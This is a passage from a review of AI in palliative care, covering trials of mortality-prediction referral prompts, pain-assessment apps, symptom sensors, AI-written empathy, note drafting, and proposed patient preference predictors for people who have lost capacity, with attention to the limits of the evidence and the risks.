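The largest effect came from a system that added up points for risk factors from a national guideline instead of using a trained model. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 562 people who had advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Staff checked the software's scores against the patients' records. At seven randomly chosen clinics, the clinician then received a message that a referral would go ahead unless they objected within 48 hours. If they did not object, a nurse phoned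 the patient to offer a visit. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics had seen a palliative specialist, compared with 8% at the other clinics.

This result suggests that how a system acts on its flags may matter more than the sophistication of the method that produces them. Courtright, who led the Palliative Connect study, makes a similar point in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics*: "Predictive models on their own do not improve care."

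### Effects on patients

The purpose of a conversation or consultation is to reduce suffering and fit treatment to what the patient wants. The Penn researchers looked for effects on treatment near death in the records of patients who died.

| Patients who died | Usual care | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Had cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Had intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
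| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the fall in late cancer treatment was statistically significant. Chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life rarely helps and can make those weeks worse, so the fall is probably a real benefit. Its size is uncertain, partly because only 24 patients in the usual care group had received treatment so late. The raw difference is about three percentage points, but after adjusting for clinic and date, the researchers estimated that the odds had fallen by 75%. When an adjustment changes a result this much, the estimate depends heavily on whether the statistical model is right.

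The Tennessee trial points in the same direction. Among patients who died, 6.5% at the clinics with automatic referral received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% at the others, but these were only six and 14 people. Palliative Connect led to more referrals for palliative care at home but had no clear effect on hospice referrals. In the Mayo trial, patients in the AI group had fewer readmissions within 60 and 90 days, a finding the researchers describe as exploratory.

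Of these four studies, only the Tennessee trial included surveys of how patients felt. It found no improvement in their quality of life or in how heard and understood they felt. This is weak evidence that the visits didn't help, because only about half of the patients who completed a first survey answered another at 24 weeks. The two surveyed groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers surveyed patients who had received palliative care in one group and a random selection of patients in the other. Patients who saw a specialist typically had about three visits, fewer than in some earlier trials that did find a benefit.

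None of the four studies measured whether patients received the care they had said they wanted. Research on AI in palliative care has this gap more generally. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found only two that measured quality of life directly. Neither tested a model that predicts death.

Earlier trials found that palliative care can improve quality of life, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit. But a hurried conversation with a doctor, prompted by a text message, may do less good than the careful ones in those trials. A hospital that adopts such a system should survey patients and bereaved relatives as well as count referrals.

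### Risk of death and need for care

Risk of death is only a rough guide to who needs a palliative team. A woman of 90 with a 40% risk of dying within six months may be comfortable at home with her family, while a man of 50 with lung disease and a 5% risk may be too breathless to sleep. Ranking patients by predicted risk of death would put her first, even though the team could probably do more for him.

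Developers still tend to predict death because hospitals record it reliably, while pain, fear or a spouse's exhaustion may not be recorded at all. *Evaluation of automated specialty palliative care in the intensive care unit* (Secunda, Krolikowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that automatic triggers for palliative consultations in intensive care also target the patients most likely to die in hospital.

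This approach can be defended because the risk of death and the need for palliative care often go together. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which hospital patients with heart failure who reported greater palliative needs were also more likely to die. The risk of death is therefore a sensible basis for deciding whom to ask about symptoms first, but not for deciding who gets help.

Some hospitals look directly for patients who need palliative care. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* describes a programme that searched new admissions for people with advanced cancer and uncontrolled symptoms, then put a palliative doctor in touch with the oncologist. Consultations increased, and staff assessed pain and spiritual needs better.

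Measuring need does not guarantee more referrals, though. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* tested a tool that combined patients' reports of their symptoms with their prognosis and the complexity of their case. Doctors referred 20% of patients before the tool was introduced and 21% afterwards, although referrals came earlier for breast and prostate cancer. The tool advised oncologists, who still had to make the referral. In Tennessee the referral went ahead unless someone stopped it, which may explain much of the difference.

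A model that learns need from past referrals may copy doctors' habit of referring some patients late and others never. Mayo also tried a model that predicts palliative need in primary care. Each week, palliative specialists reviewed the patients with the highest scores. They judged a referral appropriate in only 18% of reviews, though some of the other patients may already have had good care.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

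A prediction of death can help cause the death. If doctors conclude from a high score that a patient has no chance of survival, they may stop treatment that would have worked. The patient then dies, and the prediction appears to have been correct.

Suppose 100 patients would each have a 30% risk of dying within six months if they had full treatment, but a faulty model gives each of them a risk of 60%. Their doctors stop active treatment for half of them, and 45 of those 50 die, along with 15 of the 50 who continue treatment. A hospital that compared the predictions with the 60 deaths would find the model perfectly calibrated, even though its scores were twice the true risk and 30 people died who would have survived the six months with full treatment. Retraining the model on these deaths would reinforce the error.

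The problem can begin in the training data. Some of the deaths in it will have followed decisions to stop treatment, so the model partly learns to predict those decisions.

The trials are somewhat reassuring. In Tennessee, 31.1% of patients at the clinics with automatic referral died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7% at the others. In Palliative Connect, staff changed resuscitation instructions for about the same share of patients in both periods (29% and 30%). Patients also do not have to stop treatment to receive palliative care. In a 2010 trial by Temel and colleagues, people with advanced lung cancer who received it early lived longer than those who did not, although later trials have not consistently found this.

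The Tennessee trial was too small to rule out an increase in deaths of several percentage points, and its software scored risk factors for needing palliative care instead of showing doctors a probability of death. The evidence also covers only prompts for a conversation or referral. Using the same score to decide who gets an intensive care bed would be much riskier.

A better check is to compare survival between patients whose doctors see the prediction and similar patients whose doctors do not. In the Penn trial, the model also scored patients during the usual care periods but sent the lists to no one, so researchers could identify patients with the same scores in both conditions. A hospital could do the same by introducing a new system in randomly ordered stages.

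### Under-served groups

A model can underestimate or overestimate the risk of death for people whom the health system has served badly. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few tests and diagnoses on record, so the model may underestimate their risk and never flag them. If people in a group have died early because of poor treatment, the model may give similar patients high scores, and doctors may steer them towards comfort care when they need better treatment. A widely used US algorithm had a related flaw because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness.

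Lester and colleagues note that Black and Asian people, people in deprived areas and people who live alone are among the groups more likely to have emergency admissions and die in hospital. The researchers fear that AI systems will absorb and amplify existing bias.

But the alternative, a doctor's unprompted judgement, is also unequal. In the Penn trial, the prompts had a greater effect for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The share of their visits that led to a conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2%. In Tennessee, automatic referral raised palliative visits from 9% to 41% among non-Hispanic White patients and from 4% to 53% among everyone else. The second group was small and included people whose race or ethnicity was unknown, and the difference in effect could be due to chance.

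A default can therefore reduce inequality among the patients a system flags, but it cannot help those the system wrongly leaves out. To find them, a hospital has to check, for each group, what share of the people who died had been flagged and whether the predicted risks matched actual outcomes. Peerawong and colleagues found that studies in this field rarely discussed bias or equity in any depth.

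### The appeal of savings

Earlier palliative care can save money by preventing hospital stays and expensive treatment near death. Fierce Healthcare reported on an AI pilot at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The group had calculated that raising one hospital's hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2% would mean 15 more referrals a year and a "savings opportunity" of $411,825, or about $27,000 per referral.

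Care that costs less can also be better for patients, because many would rather be at home than in intensive care. It is uncertain whether these models save much money. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Technologies, Applicability, and Trade-Offs of AI in Palliative Care* that studies in older adults had suggested savings without directly evaluating them.

A hospital may start to treat referral as the goal. If managers measure success by hospice enrolment, a patient who talks through the options and chooses more chemotherapy counts as a failure, even though the conversation was successful. Comparing clinicians by the number of conversations they hold creates a similar pressure, because it rewards brief or badly timed conversations as much as good ones. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by keeping financial targets away from the clinicians who talk to patients, and by recording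 whether patients got what they asked for, including more treatment.

### Whether to tell patients their score

Patients may not know that a model has estimated their risk of death. The ethics board for the Penn trial waived the consent requirement because it considered the trial's risk minimal. Even the clinicians' list described patients indirectly, as people "who may benefit" from a serious illness conversation.

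The case for telling patients is that the prediction is about them and may influence what their doctor does. Someone with a high predicted risk might want to put their affairs in order, see a distant relative or question whether another round of treatment is worthwhile. They might also know a reason the model is wrong. If a patient asks why the doctor is raising the subject now, it would be misleading for the doctor not to mention the text message they received about the prediction that morning.

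Clinicians also have good reasons not to volunteer the number. Even a well-calibrated score of 35% can't show whether this patient will be among those who die, and it may not reflect yesterday's scan or a drug that became available after the model was trained. If the model is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients, the number will be wrong as well as frightening. Some people do not want a forecast. The score also doesn't predict what a patient would choose, though other software tries to.

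There is little evidence on how patients react to such scores. Peerawong and colleagues found that studies seldom discussed how to tell patients about the AI or ask for their consent. In Mayo's primary care pilot, one doctor's impression was that some patients and families found it easier to accept a referral when they heard that an algorithm had identified a need. If so, an algorithm's apparent authority could also persuade people to accept something they would otherwise question.

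It is probably best to let patients decide how much they want to know. The doctor can ask them, explain that a computer program's estimate prompted the conversation, and give a prognosis that combines the estimate with the doctor's own judgement. Patients who want the estimate itself should be able to have it, along with an explanation of how often the program is wrong. Many patients can read their records online, so hospitals need to make sure nobody first sees their predicted risk of death while alone at home.

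### The clinician's power to decline

All of these systems let a clinician stop the prompt or referral. This can protect patients, because clinicians know things that are not in the record. A patient may have discussed their wishes the day before, or be waiting for a scan result that could change their prognosis. A call from a stranger offering palliative care could be distressing at that point.

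But the veto can also deprive patients of an offer they would have accepted. Doctors' reluctance is one reason palliative care comes late, and a veto allows that reluctance to continue. A palliative care clinician quoted by Penn Medicine says ward teams sometimes assume patients do not want to discuss palliative care, when patients are often glad of the visit once someone explains what it is. Ward teams in Palliative Connect turned down 43% of the triggered consultations, and some of those patients might have accepted.

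In Tennessee, clinicians had to give a reason for opting out, and they opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. The most common reason, given for 12 patients, was that their symptoms or condition were not severe enough. For seven others, the clinician thought it was too early. Either reason could be sound for a particular patient, but "too early" may also reflect the mistaken belief that palliative care is only for the dying.

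The nurse then offered the other 265 patients a visit, and 99 did not agree to one. Patients were evidently able to refuse for themselves, which weakens the case for having clinicians refuse for them.

A doctor who never opened the message counted as having no objection, so the low opt-out rate does not mean that clinicians approved of the other referrals. This arrangement reaches more patients than a system that waits for approval, but it provides less human oversight than readers might infer from the figures. Staff in Tennessee partly made up for this by checking each patient's record before the message went out.

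Penn is testing other ways to share the decision. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) describes a trial at six hospitals in which the software prompts clinicians to choose between providing palliative care themselves and calling in specialists. The main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over six months. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a trial that prompts cancer patients as well as clinicians, so that patients can raise the subject even if their doctor does not.

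Clinicians should still be able to delay an offer of palliative care, or stop one that would do harm, as long as they give a reason and someone reviews the refusals. If a doctor's only reason is that the patient would not want it, the hospital should ask the patient.

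## Symptoms, conversations and records in palliative care

A palliative team's daily work is largely relieving symptoms, talking with patients and families, and recording what each patient wants. Developers have built AI for all three tasks, but few people have tested it on patients. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in palliative and supportive care* (2026) reviewed 199 studies in cancer care. Most of the systems helped professionals, mainly by making predictions. Patients or carers used the AI themselves in only 26 studies, and large language models were rare.

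### Reading pain from a face

A person with advanced dementia may be in severe pain and unable to say so. PainChek, an app for phones and tablets, estimates pain from observable signs. A carer points the camera at the person's face for three seconds, and the software looks for nine small muscle movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The carer then checks for 33 other signs, including crying, restlessness and resisting care. Each sign present adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

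The AI contributes at most nine of the 42 points. If a person's pain showed only in their face, the app could rate it no higher than mild. Most of the score depends on what the carer notices. A nurse or doctor still has to decide whether to give pain relief.

Nursing homes already use the app on a large scale. In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents, mostly in Australia, between 2018 and 2023. Nearly 15,000 staff carried out the assessments after two hours' training. The company behind PainChek supplied the data and employed one of the researchers. The study shows that care staff can use the app routinely, but did not test whether the scores were accurate. Residents whom staff marked as distressed had 12 times the odds of a moderate or severe pain score, but this is partly circular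 because the app adds a point for distress.

Pain is harder to assess on hospital wards, because staff may have met the patient only that morning. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals, with researchers rather than ward staff doing the scoring. When patients were at rest, 14% of PainChek assessments showed pain, compared with 40% on PAINAD, another observer scale used with the same patients. After patients had moved, for example from bed to chair, the figures were 33% and 51%.

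Two researchers scoring the same patient at rest chose the same PainChek category 78% of the time. Almost all patients were rated "no pain", so two people choosing at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sampson and colleagues also used a statistic designed for such lopsided data, which gave 0.76. The study had too few patients with obvious pain at rest to show how well observers agree when scoring them.

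### Why pain is hard to validate

Researchers usually validate a pain scale by asking people how much they hurt. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains that this often fails in advanced dementia, so clinicians must rely on indirect signs. The usual substitute is to compare one observer scale with another. In *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale in 22 care home residents.

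In the London study, PainChek scores at rest had a correlation of 0.76 with the Abbey scale but only 0.53 with PAINAD. Sampson and colleagues expected good agreement with the Abbey scale because the two tools are based on similar ideas, but that similarity also makes their agreement weak evidence of accuracy. If Parkinson's disease has stiffened a man's face, two scales that both rely on grimacing may both wrongly rate him as comfortable. When scales disagree, as PainChek and PAINAD did, there is no third measure to settle which is right.

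Treatment offers a partial check on a pain score. If the score falls after a dose of painkiller, the patient was probably in pain. But strong painkillers also cause drowsiness, and a drowsy person grimaces less whether or not the pain has gone.

The London researchers excluded people who were about to die, so their results provide little evidence about the last days of life, when a patient may be too weak to grimace or cry out. A low pain score should never be a reason to withhold pain relief from a patient whose daughter says her mother goes quiet when in pain.

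### Monitors, sensors and speech

Other systems collect signs of distress without anyone making an assessment. Peerawong and colleagues describe a German hospital study that put radar units under patients' beds to measure heart rate without touching them. Across groups of 34 and 19 patients, the average reading was within one beat per minute of an electrocardiogram. Agreement was only moderate, but the averages were close because readings that were too high and too low cancelled out. A fast heart rate can come from pain, fever or fear, so a nurse would have to find out which.

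Wearable devices place a greater burden on patients. In a study of 40 people with terminal cancer in Taiwan, some had trouble charging their smartwatches or developed mild skin irritation, and researchers lost days of data when phones failed to upload it. A study in Cyprus used smartwatch data and questionnaires from 999 people with advanced cancer to estimate their quality of life, with an average error of about 24%. It did not test whether these estimates improved anyone's care.

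Sensors in the home are less of a burden. *The potential and pitfalls of AI in palliative care* (Nwosu, 2026) describes systems that learn how often a patient opens the fridge or an inside door, and alert the family or palliative team if the pattern changes. The person who gets the alert has to interpret it. A patient who has stopped opening the fridge may have fallen, in which case an ambulance would help. But they may be losing their appetite, as people normally do near death, and then an ambulance might do harm.

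Software can also try to pick out symptoms from what patients say, which could spare them a questionnaire. Peerawong and colleagues report a Japanese study of 100 people receiving palliative care at home. The speech recognition rate was only 55.6%. For five symptoms, the system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, ranged from 0.31 to 0.46. A system scoring 0.46 might catch 46 of every 100 reports of a symptom and add 54 false ones. A nurse could use the output as a prompt to ask more questions, but not as a record of how the patient feels.

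### An app for cancer pain

The strongest evidence in this area comes from a trial of ePAL, a phone app for people with cancer pain. According to *Telemedicine and cancer care in India*, the app sent daily advice and asked patients to rate their pain three times a week. Depending on the rating, it offered tips for managing the pain or directed the patient to further help. Patients therefore acted on its advice without a clinician approving each message.

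Researchers gave the app to 56 people with metastatic cancer and usual care to another 56. After eight weeks, average pain was 2.99 out of 10 in the app group and 4.05 in the usual-care group. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* reports four pain-related hospital admissions with the app and 20 without it. Quality of life did not differ between the groups, but anxiety scores rose in the app group relative to the usual-care group, perhaps because being asked about pain so often reminded people of their illness.

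The ePAL trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from AI. In another cancer trial, patients who reported symptoms through a website that alerted their care team lived longer than patients who discussed symptoms only at appointments. Regular questions and a prompt response may matter more than the software that chooses the advice. Many hospice patients would also not have qualified for the ePAL trial. Its protocol, *Pain Management in Cancer Patients Using a Mobile App*, excluded anyone whom doctors expected to live less than two months. Participants also needed a mobile phone and had to read English.

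### Whose words patients prefer

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic asked whether patients would rather read comforting words from a doctor or from AI. The participants in *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship* were 202 adults with cancer who were already attending a palliative care clinic. According to the trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, each patient saw two short statements, one written by a palliative care physician and the other by AI, both from the same instructions. Half of the surveys identified who had written each statement. The researchers expected that patients who knew would tend to prefer the physician's statement.

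CAPC, a US organisation that promotes palliative care, summarises a later analysis of statements about fear and anxiety over cancer treatment. With the instructions and length held constant, 72.4% of patients preferred the AI's statement. CAPC does not give separate results for patients who knew who had written the statements and those who did not. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* covers a 2025 Duke University survey outside palliative care. People in that survey slightly preferred AI-written messages but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

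The Mayo result may depend heavily on the particular statements compared. If all 202 patients compared the same two texts, the study included only a tiny sample of doctors' writing. The AI's language was uniformly positive, while the physicians' statements came out as negative. Patients' preferences were most strongly linked to words expressing trust and joy. But software that rates the mood of a text may count "I can see how frightening this is" as negative, and palliative clinicians often name a fear deliberately so that the patient can talk about it. Patients in a survey might prefer a more cheerful sentence that would be less useful to someone whose treatment is failing.

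The survey also measured only which words people liked, and nobody in it had to depend on whoever wrote them afterwards. A doctor who has known a patient for a year may notice that he no longer mentions his garden, and can sit with him after bad news and come back the next day. The patient may find that doctor's words more comforting than a program's, even if they are clumsier. *Empathic AI for Patient-Centered Cancer Care* similarly distinguishes human empathy, which comes from experience, relationships and moral judgement, from software that imitates it by recognising patterns.

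Most other comparisons have the same limits. The meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found that AI had an advantage in written exchanges. But nearly all of its studies hid the author's identity, and none compared clinicians with AI that speaks aloud.

AI may be more useful for drafting text that a clinician then corrects. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* used 15 questions about three fictional patients near death in intensive care. Answers that ChatGPT drafted and physicians revised scored higher than answers by either alone, especially for empathy. The study could not show whether the higher scores came from the AI draft or from a second round of editing, which might improve any answer. Still, a physician reads every word before the family does, which is a protection when the subject is whether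 to continue life support.

### Practising hard conversations

AI can also play the patient when clinicians practise conversations. Medical schools often hire actors for this, which is expensive and limits how often students can repeat a conversation. In *PAL*, Sehgal, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed conversational software to simulate patients for palliative care training. A trainee can make mistakes in delivering bad news, see how the simulated patient reacts, and try again without hurting a real patient.

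If students learn that a certain phrase calms a computer-simulated patient, they may repeat it by rote to dying patients, who may need something else. Rizvi, in *Artificial Empathy*, argues that future doctors need to practise sitting with grief without rushing to fix it. Silence is an important part of that, and it is hard to practise in a typed exchange. Simulated patients probably work best as rehearsal for sessions with an experienced teacher. The best measure of the training would be whether patients and families later notice a difference.

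### Drafting notes

Nwosu hopes that software that drafts clinical notes will give staff more time with patients. *AI-Supported Documentation and Clinical Monitoring in Palliative Care* (2025) is an early observational study of GPT-based tools of this kind in palliative care.

AI can also condense long files. In a small US study that Peerawong and colleagues describe, a language model summarized insurance claims for three seriously ill patients. Three members of a palliative team found the summaries good enough to help assess what the patients needed, but not to recommend treatment. They were also concerned about length and confidentiality.

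Subtle errors are unusually easy to make in a palliative care note. Suppose a man says, "I don't want to be kept alive on machines," and an AI drafts a note saying that he refuses resuscitation. He may have meant months on a ventilator, and might still want doctors to try to restart his heart. If he looked at his wife before answering, a transcript would leave that out too. A doctor signing notes at the end of a long day could easily miss the change, because the sentence reads well and is close to what he said. The simplest safeguard is to read the wish back to the patient before signing.

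### Finding recorded wishes

A patient's wishes can be scattered across years of letters, admission notes and scanned forms. Emergency staff do not have time to search these by hand, but a language model can find passages about resuscitation, ventilators or where the patient wants to die and show them to a clinician in seconds.

The search has to do more than find the right words, because a note may describe a daughter's wishes rather than the patient's, or a wish that applied only during one operation. The patient may also have changed their mind since. A recorded wish also differs from a current medical order not to attempt resuscitation, which emergency staff normally act on.

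If 80 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had a recorded refusal of resuscitation, software with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity would find 76 of them and miss four. It would also report a refusal for about 18 patients who never made one, so nearly one in five of the refusals it reported would be false.

If the software misses a patient's refusal of treatment, the patient may spend their last minutes undergoing chest compressions, which can break ribs and rarely save someone already dying of advanced illness. If it wrongly reports a refusal, the patient may die when doctors could have saved them. Clinicians can catch a false refusal if the software shows the original passage, with its date and author, and they read it before acting. A missed refusal is harder to catch because the software shows no passage to check. Staff should therefore treat "No recorded wishes found" as a prompt to ask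 the patient or family, and never as evidence that the patient wants all possible treatment.

The topics of *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, a US National Academies webinar series in October 2026, included what AI may miss or distort when it interprets clinical notes and conversations.

### What patients, carers and staff say

For *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about AI in palliative care: six patients, four carers, five clinicians, three ethicists and four people who were both clinicians and ethicists. Participants put the relationship between doctor and patient ahead of how well the AI performs, and thought people have intuition and a feel for nuance that AI lacks. They also thought AI could improve efficiency, reach more patients and make the approach to serious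 illness more consistent.

They agreed that AI tools need oversight and that patients should learn how the tools work. Rhee and colleagues recommend oversight committees, education for patients, and a rule that hospitals use the data only for clinical care. These views fit with the Mayo survey better than they may seem to, because a patient can prefer a sentence written by an AI and still want a doctor they know to speak to them.

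Hospice staff in England had similar priorities. *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* (Ahmad, Mason and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with three doctors, two occupational therapists and a nurse at one hospice. None had any training in AI and most had never used it at work, but they were fairly positive about it. One participant wanted software to check the whole database each day for patients with particularly bad symptoms or heavy use of as-needed medicines, then present its findings and ask staff to confirm them. Others worried about privacy, and one said of palliative care that "our strength is based on human connections".

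This is very little evidence for designing the care of dying people. The hospice interviews took place in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the staff were not judging software that can hold a conversation or draft a note. In the US study, the researchers recruited all the patients and carers through one hospital clinic, and chose the clinicians and ethicists partly for their knowledge of AI and interest in it. Six patients cannot represent the range of people who receive palliative care. Recruiting at a clinic also tends to leave out people too ill to travel, and interviews cannot include those who can no longer speak for themselves, even though software may be used to analyse their faces and search their records.

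## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would want

Many people lose the capacity to make medical decisions before they die, through dementia, a stroke or sedation in intensive care. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, notes that most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and that very few of these patients can take part in the decision. Researchers have proposed using AI to predict what such a patient would have chosen.

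### The present rule

Doctors first look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient has said which treatments they would want. If there isn't one, or it doesn't cover the situation, a surrogate decides for the patient. The patient may have named this person in advance. If not, most US states set the order in which doctors should turn to relatives. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. When nobody can tell what that would be, the surrogate usually decides based on the patient's best interests.

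*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question (what the patient would have decided) with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. An AI prediction can help only with the factual question.

The rule also varies between countries. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Singapore making resuscitation decisions do not legally have to follow a patient's advance care plan or an appointed proxy's instructions, but must consider the patient's best interests.

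### How often surrogates are right

Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same team's 2006 meta-analysis of 16 studies. In these studies, researchers described a situation to a patient who could still make decisions, and asked whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The researchers separately asked the patient's surrogate to predict the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

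Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than relatives whom the law would have appointed. Talking about treatment wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, so the talks may increase surrogates' confidence more than their knowledge. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did.

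All of these figures come from hypothetical cases. In one, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. A patient who is actually in a coma cannot answer that question. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. But real surrogates may also have weeks to talk to doctors and other relatives, which surrogates in the studies did not have.

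*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time, so the surrogates' 68% is a clear improvement. But a stranger who knew what most people want could also do better than random guessing. In one national US survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who assumed that everyone would refuse would be right three times out of four.

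### Predicting from what similar people choose

Shalowitz and colleagues turned this idea into a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. They tested the rule on the earlier scenarios that had suitable data. Although it used no information about the individual patient, not even their age, it matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates did (78.4%). Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

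In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would work in four steps:

1. Researchers survey a large, representative sample of the public. They ask about characteristics such as age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and about which treatments each person would want in various hypothetical conditions.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
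3. When a patient loses capacity and has left no clear instructions, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics, their condition and the treatment under consideration.
4. The model estimates the probability that the patient would want the treatment.

For example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease might develop pneumonia. If the model predicted that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics in his condition, that would be strong evidence that he would too, but assuming refusal would still be wrong for one in ten of them.

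To validate the predictor, researchers could leave some survey participants out of the training data, predict their answers, and ask their surrogates to do the same. They would need to report false predictions of refusal and of consent separately, because the two errors do different kinds of harm and overall accuracy can hide them. For example, if 700 of 1,000 patients would refuse CPR, a program that predicted refusal for everyone would be 70% accurate but wrong about all 300 who wanted it. Researchers would also need to check the model's calibration.

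The first machine-learning version, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data a hospital would probably have on record, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until each fifth had been the test group.

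The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. This is the best direct evidence for preference prediction so far, because the models and the partners answered the same question about the same people. But 70.6% is modest, since a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 65% if 65% of the participants had wanted CPR. The study also covered only CPR, and someone's answer about that may be a poor guide to whether they would want months on a ventilator or a feeding tube.

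### A model trained on one person's words

Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), which would base its predictions on the individual patient instead of on similar people. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, or train it further, on text by and about one patient. This shifts the model's replies towards that person's views and style.

The training text could include emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Patients could also answer questions about treatment while they were well, or play a game that made them choose between, say, a longer life and more independence. Relatives could answer questions about a patient who had already lost capacity. Developers could give medical material more influence by training on it more times than on, for example, a shopping history.

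A doctor or relative would then describe the situation and ask what the patient would want. The model would predict the patient's choice, how certain they would be and how strongly they would feel about it. It would also predict how the patient would want others to make the decision, including how much to involve the family.

Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman whose brain was severely damaged when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. A model based on similar people might predict that she would refuse it, because most young women would, even if her own writing indicated that she would want it.

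Researchers could validate a P4 with hypothetical scenarios, as with Rid and Wendler's predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make the prediction from earlier data and compare it with what the patient says they want shortly before losing capacity and, if possible, after recovering. Even this would not be conclusive, because a serious illness can change what a person wants.

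As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Much of their case rests on studies of other kinds of preference. In one, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched participants' original answers about 85% as well as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Its accuracy was therefore below 85%. If participants repeated 80% of their original answers, for example, the model would have matched about 68% of those answers.

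*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a weaker result from an experiment in which language models imitating particular people predicted those people's choices with less than 60% accuracy. Neither this experiment nor the Stanford interviews involved medical decisions, so both are uncertain guides to how a P4 would perform.

### Language models on end-of-life choices

Sim and colleagues came closer to the real task in workshops in Singapore, where 15 people aged 40 or over trained a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as their proxy. After the participants entered their preferences, they and the system considered whether doctors should attempt CPR in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing. The participants agreed with 86.7% of the system's decisions, or about 65 out of 75.

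That is well above the usual figure for surrogates, but the task was easier because the participants had just told the system what they wanted, while surrogates often rely on memories of old conversations. The study tested whether a model can apply recent instructions to a new case, so it did not show that a model can infer someone's wishes from years of emails.

Nolan, Balch and colleagues also gave models the patient's values directly in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*. They wrote 50 simulated cases of patients who had lost capacity and asked language models to recommend treatment. Earp and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can produce medically reasonable recommendations from clinical notes and a profile of the patient's values. In real cases, that profile is often missing.

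*Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes a study in which researchers asked five language models to resolve complex clinical ethics cases. Newer versions have since replaced all five models. Such a study can examine how a model reasons about what doctors ought to do, but a model that reasons well about ethics could still fail to predict what a particular patient would choose.

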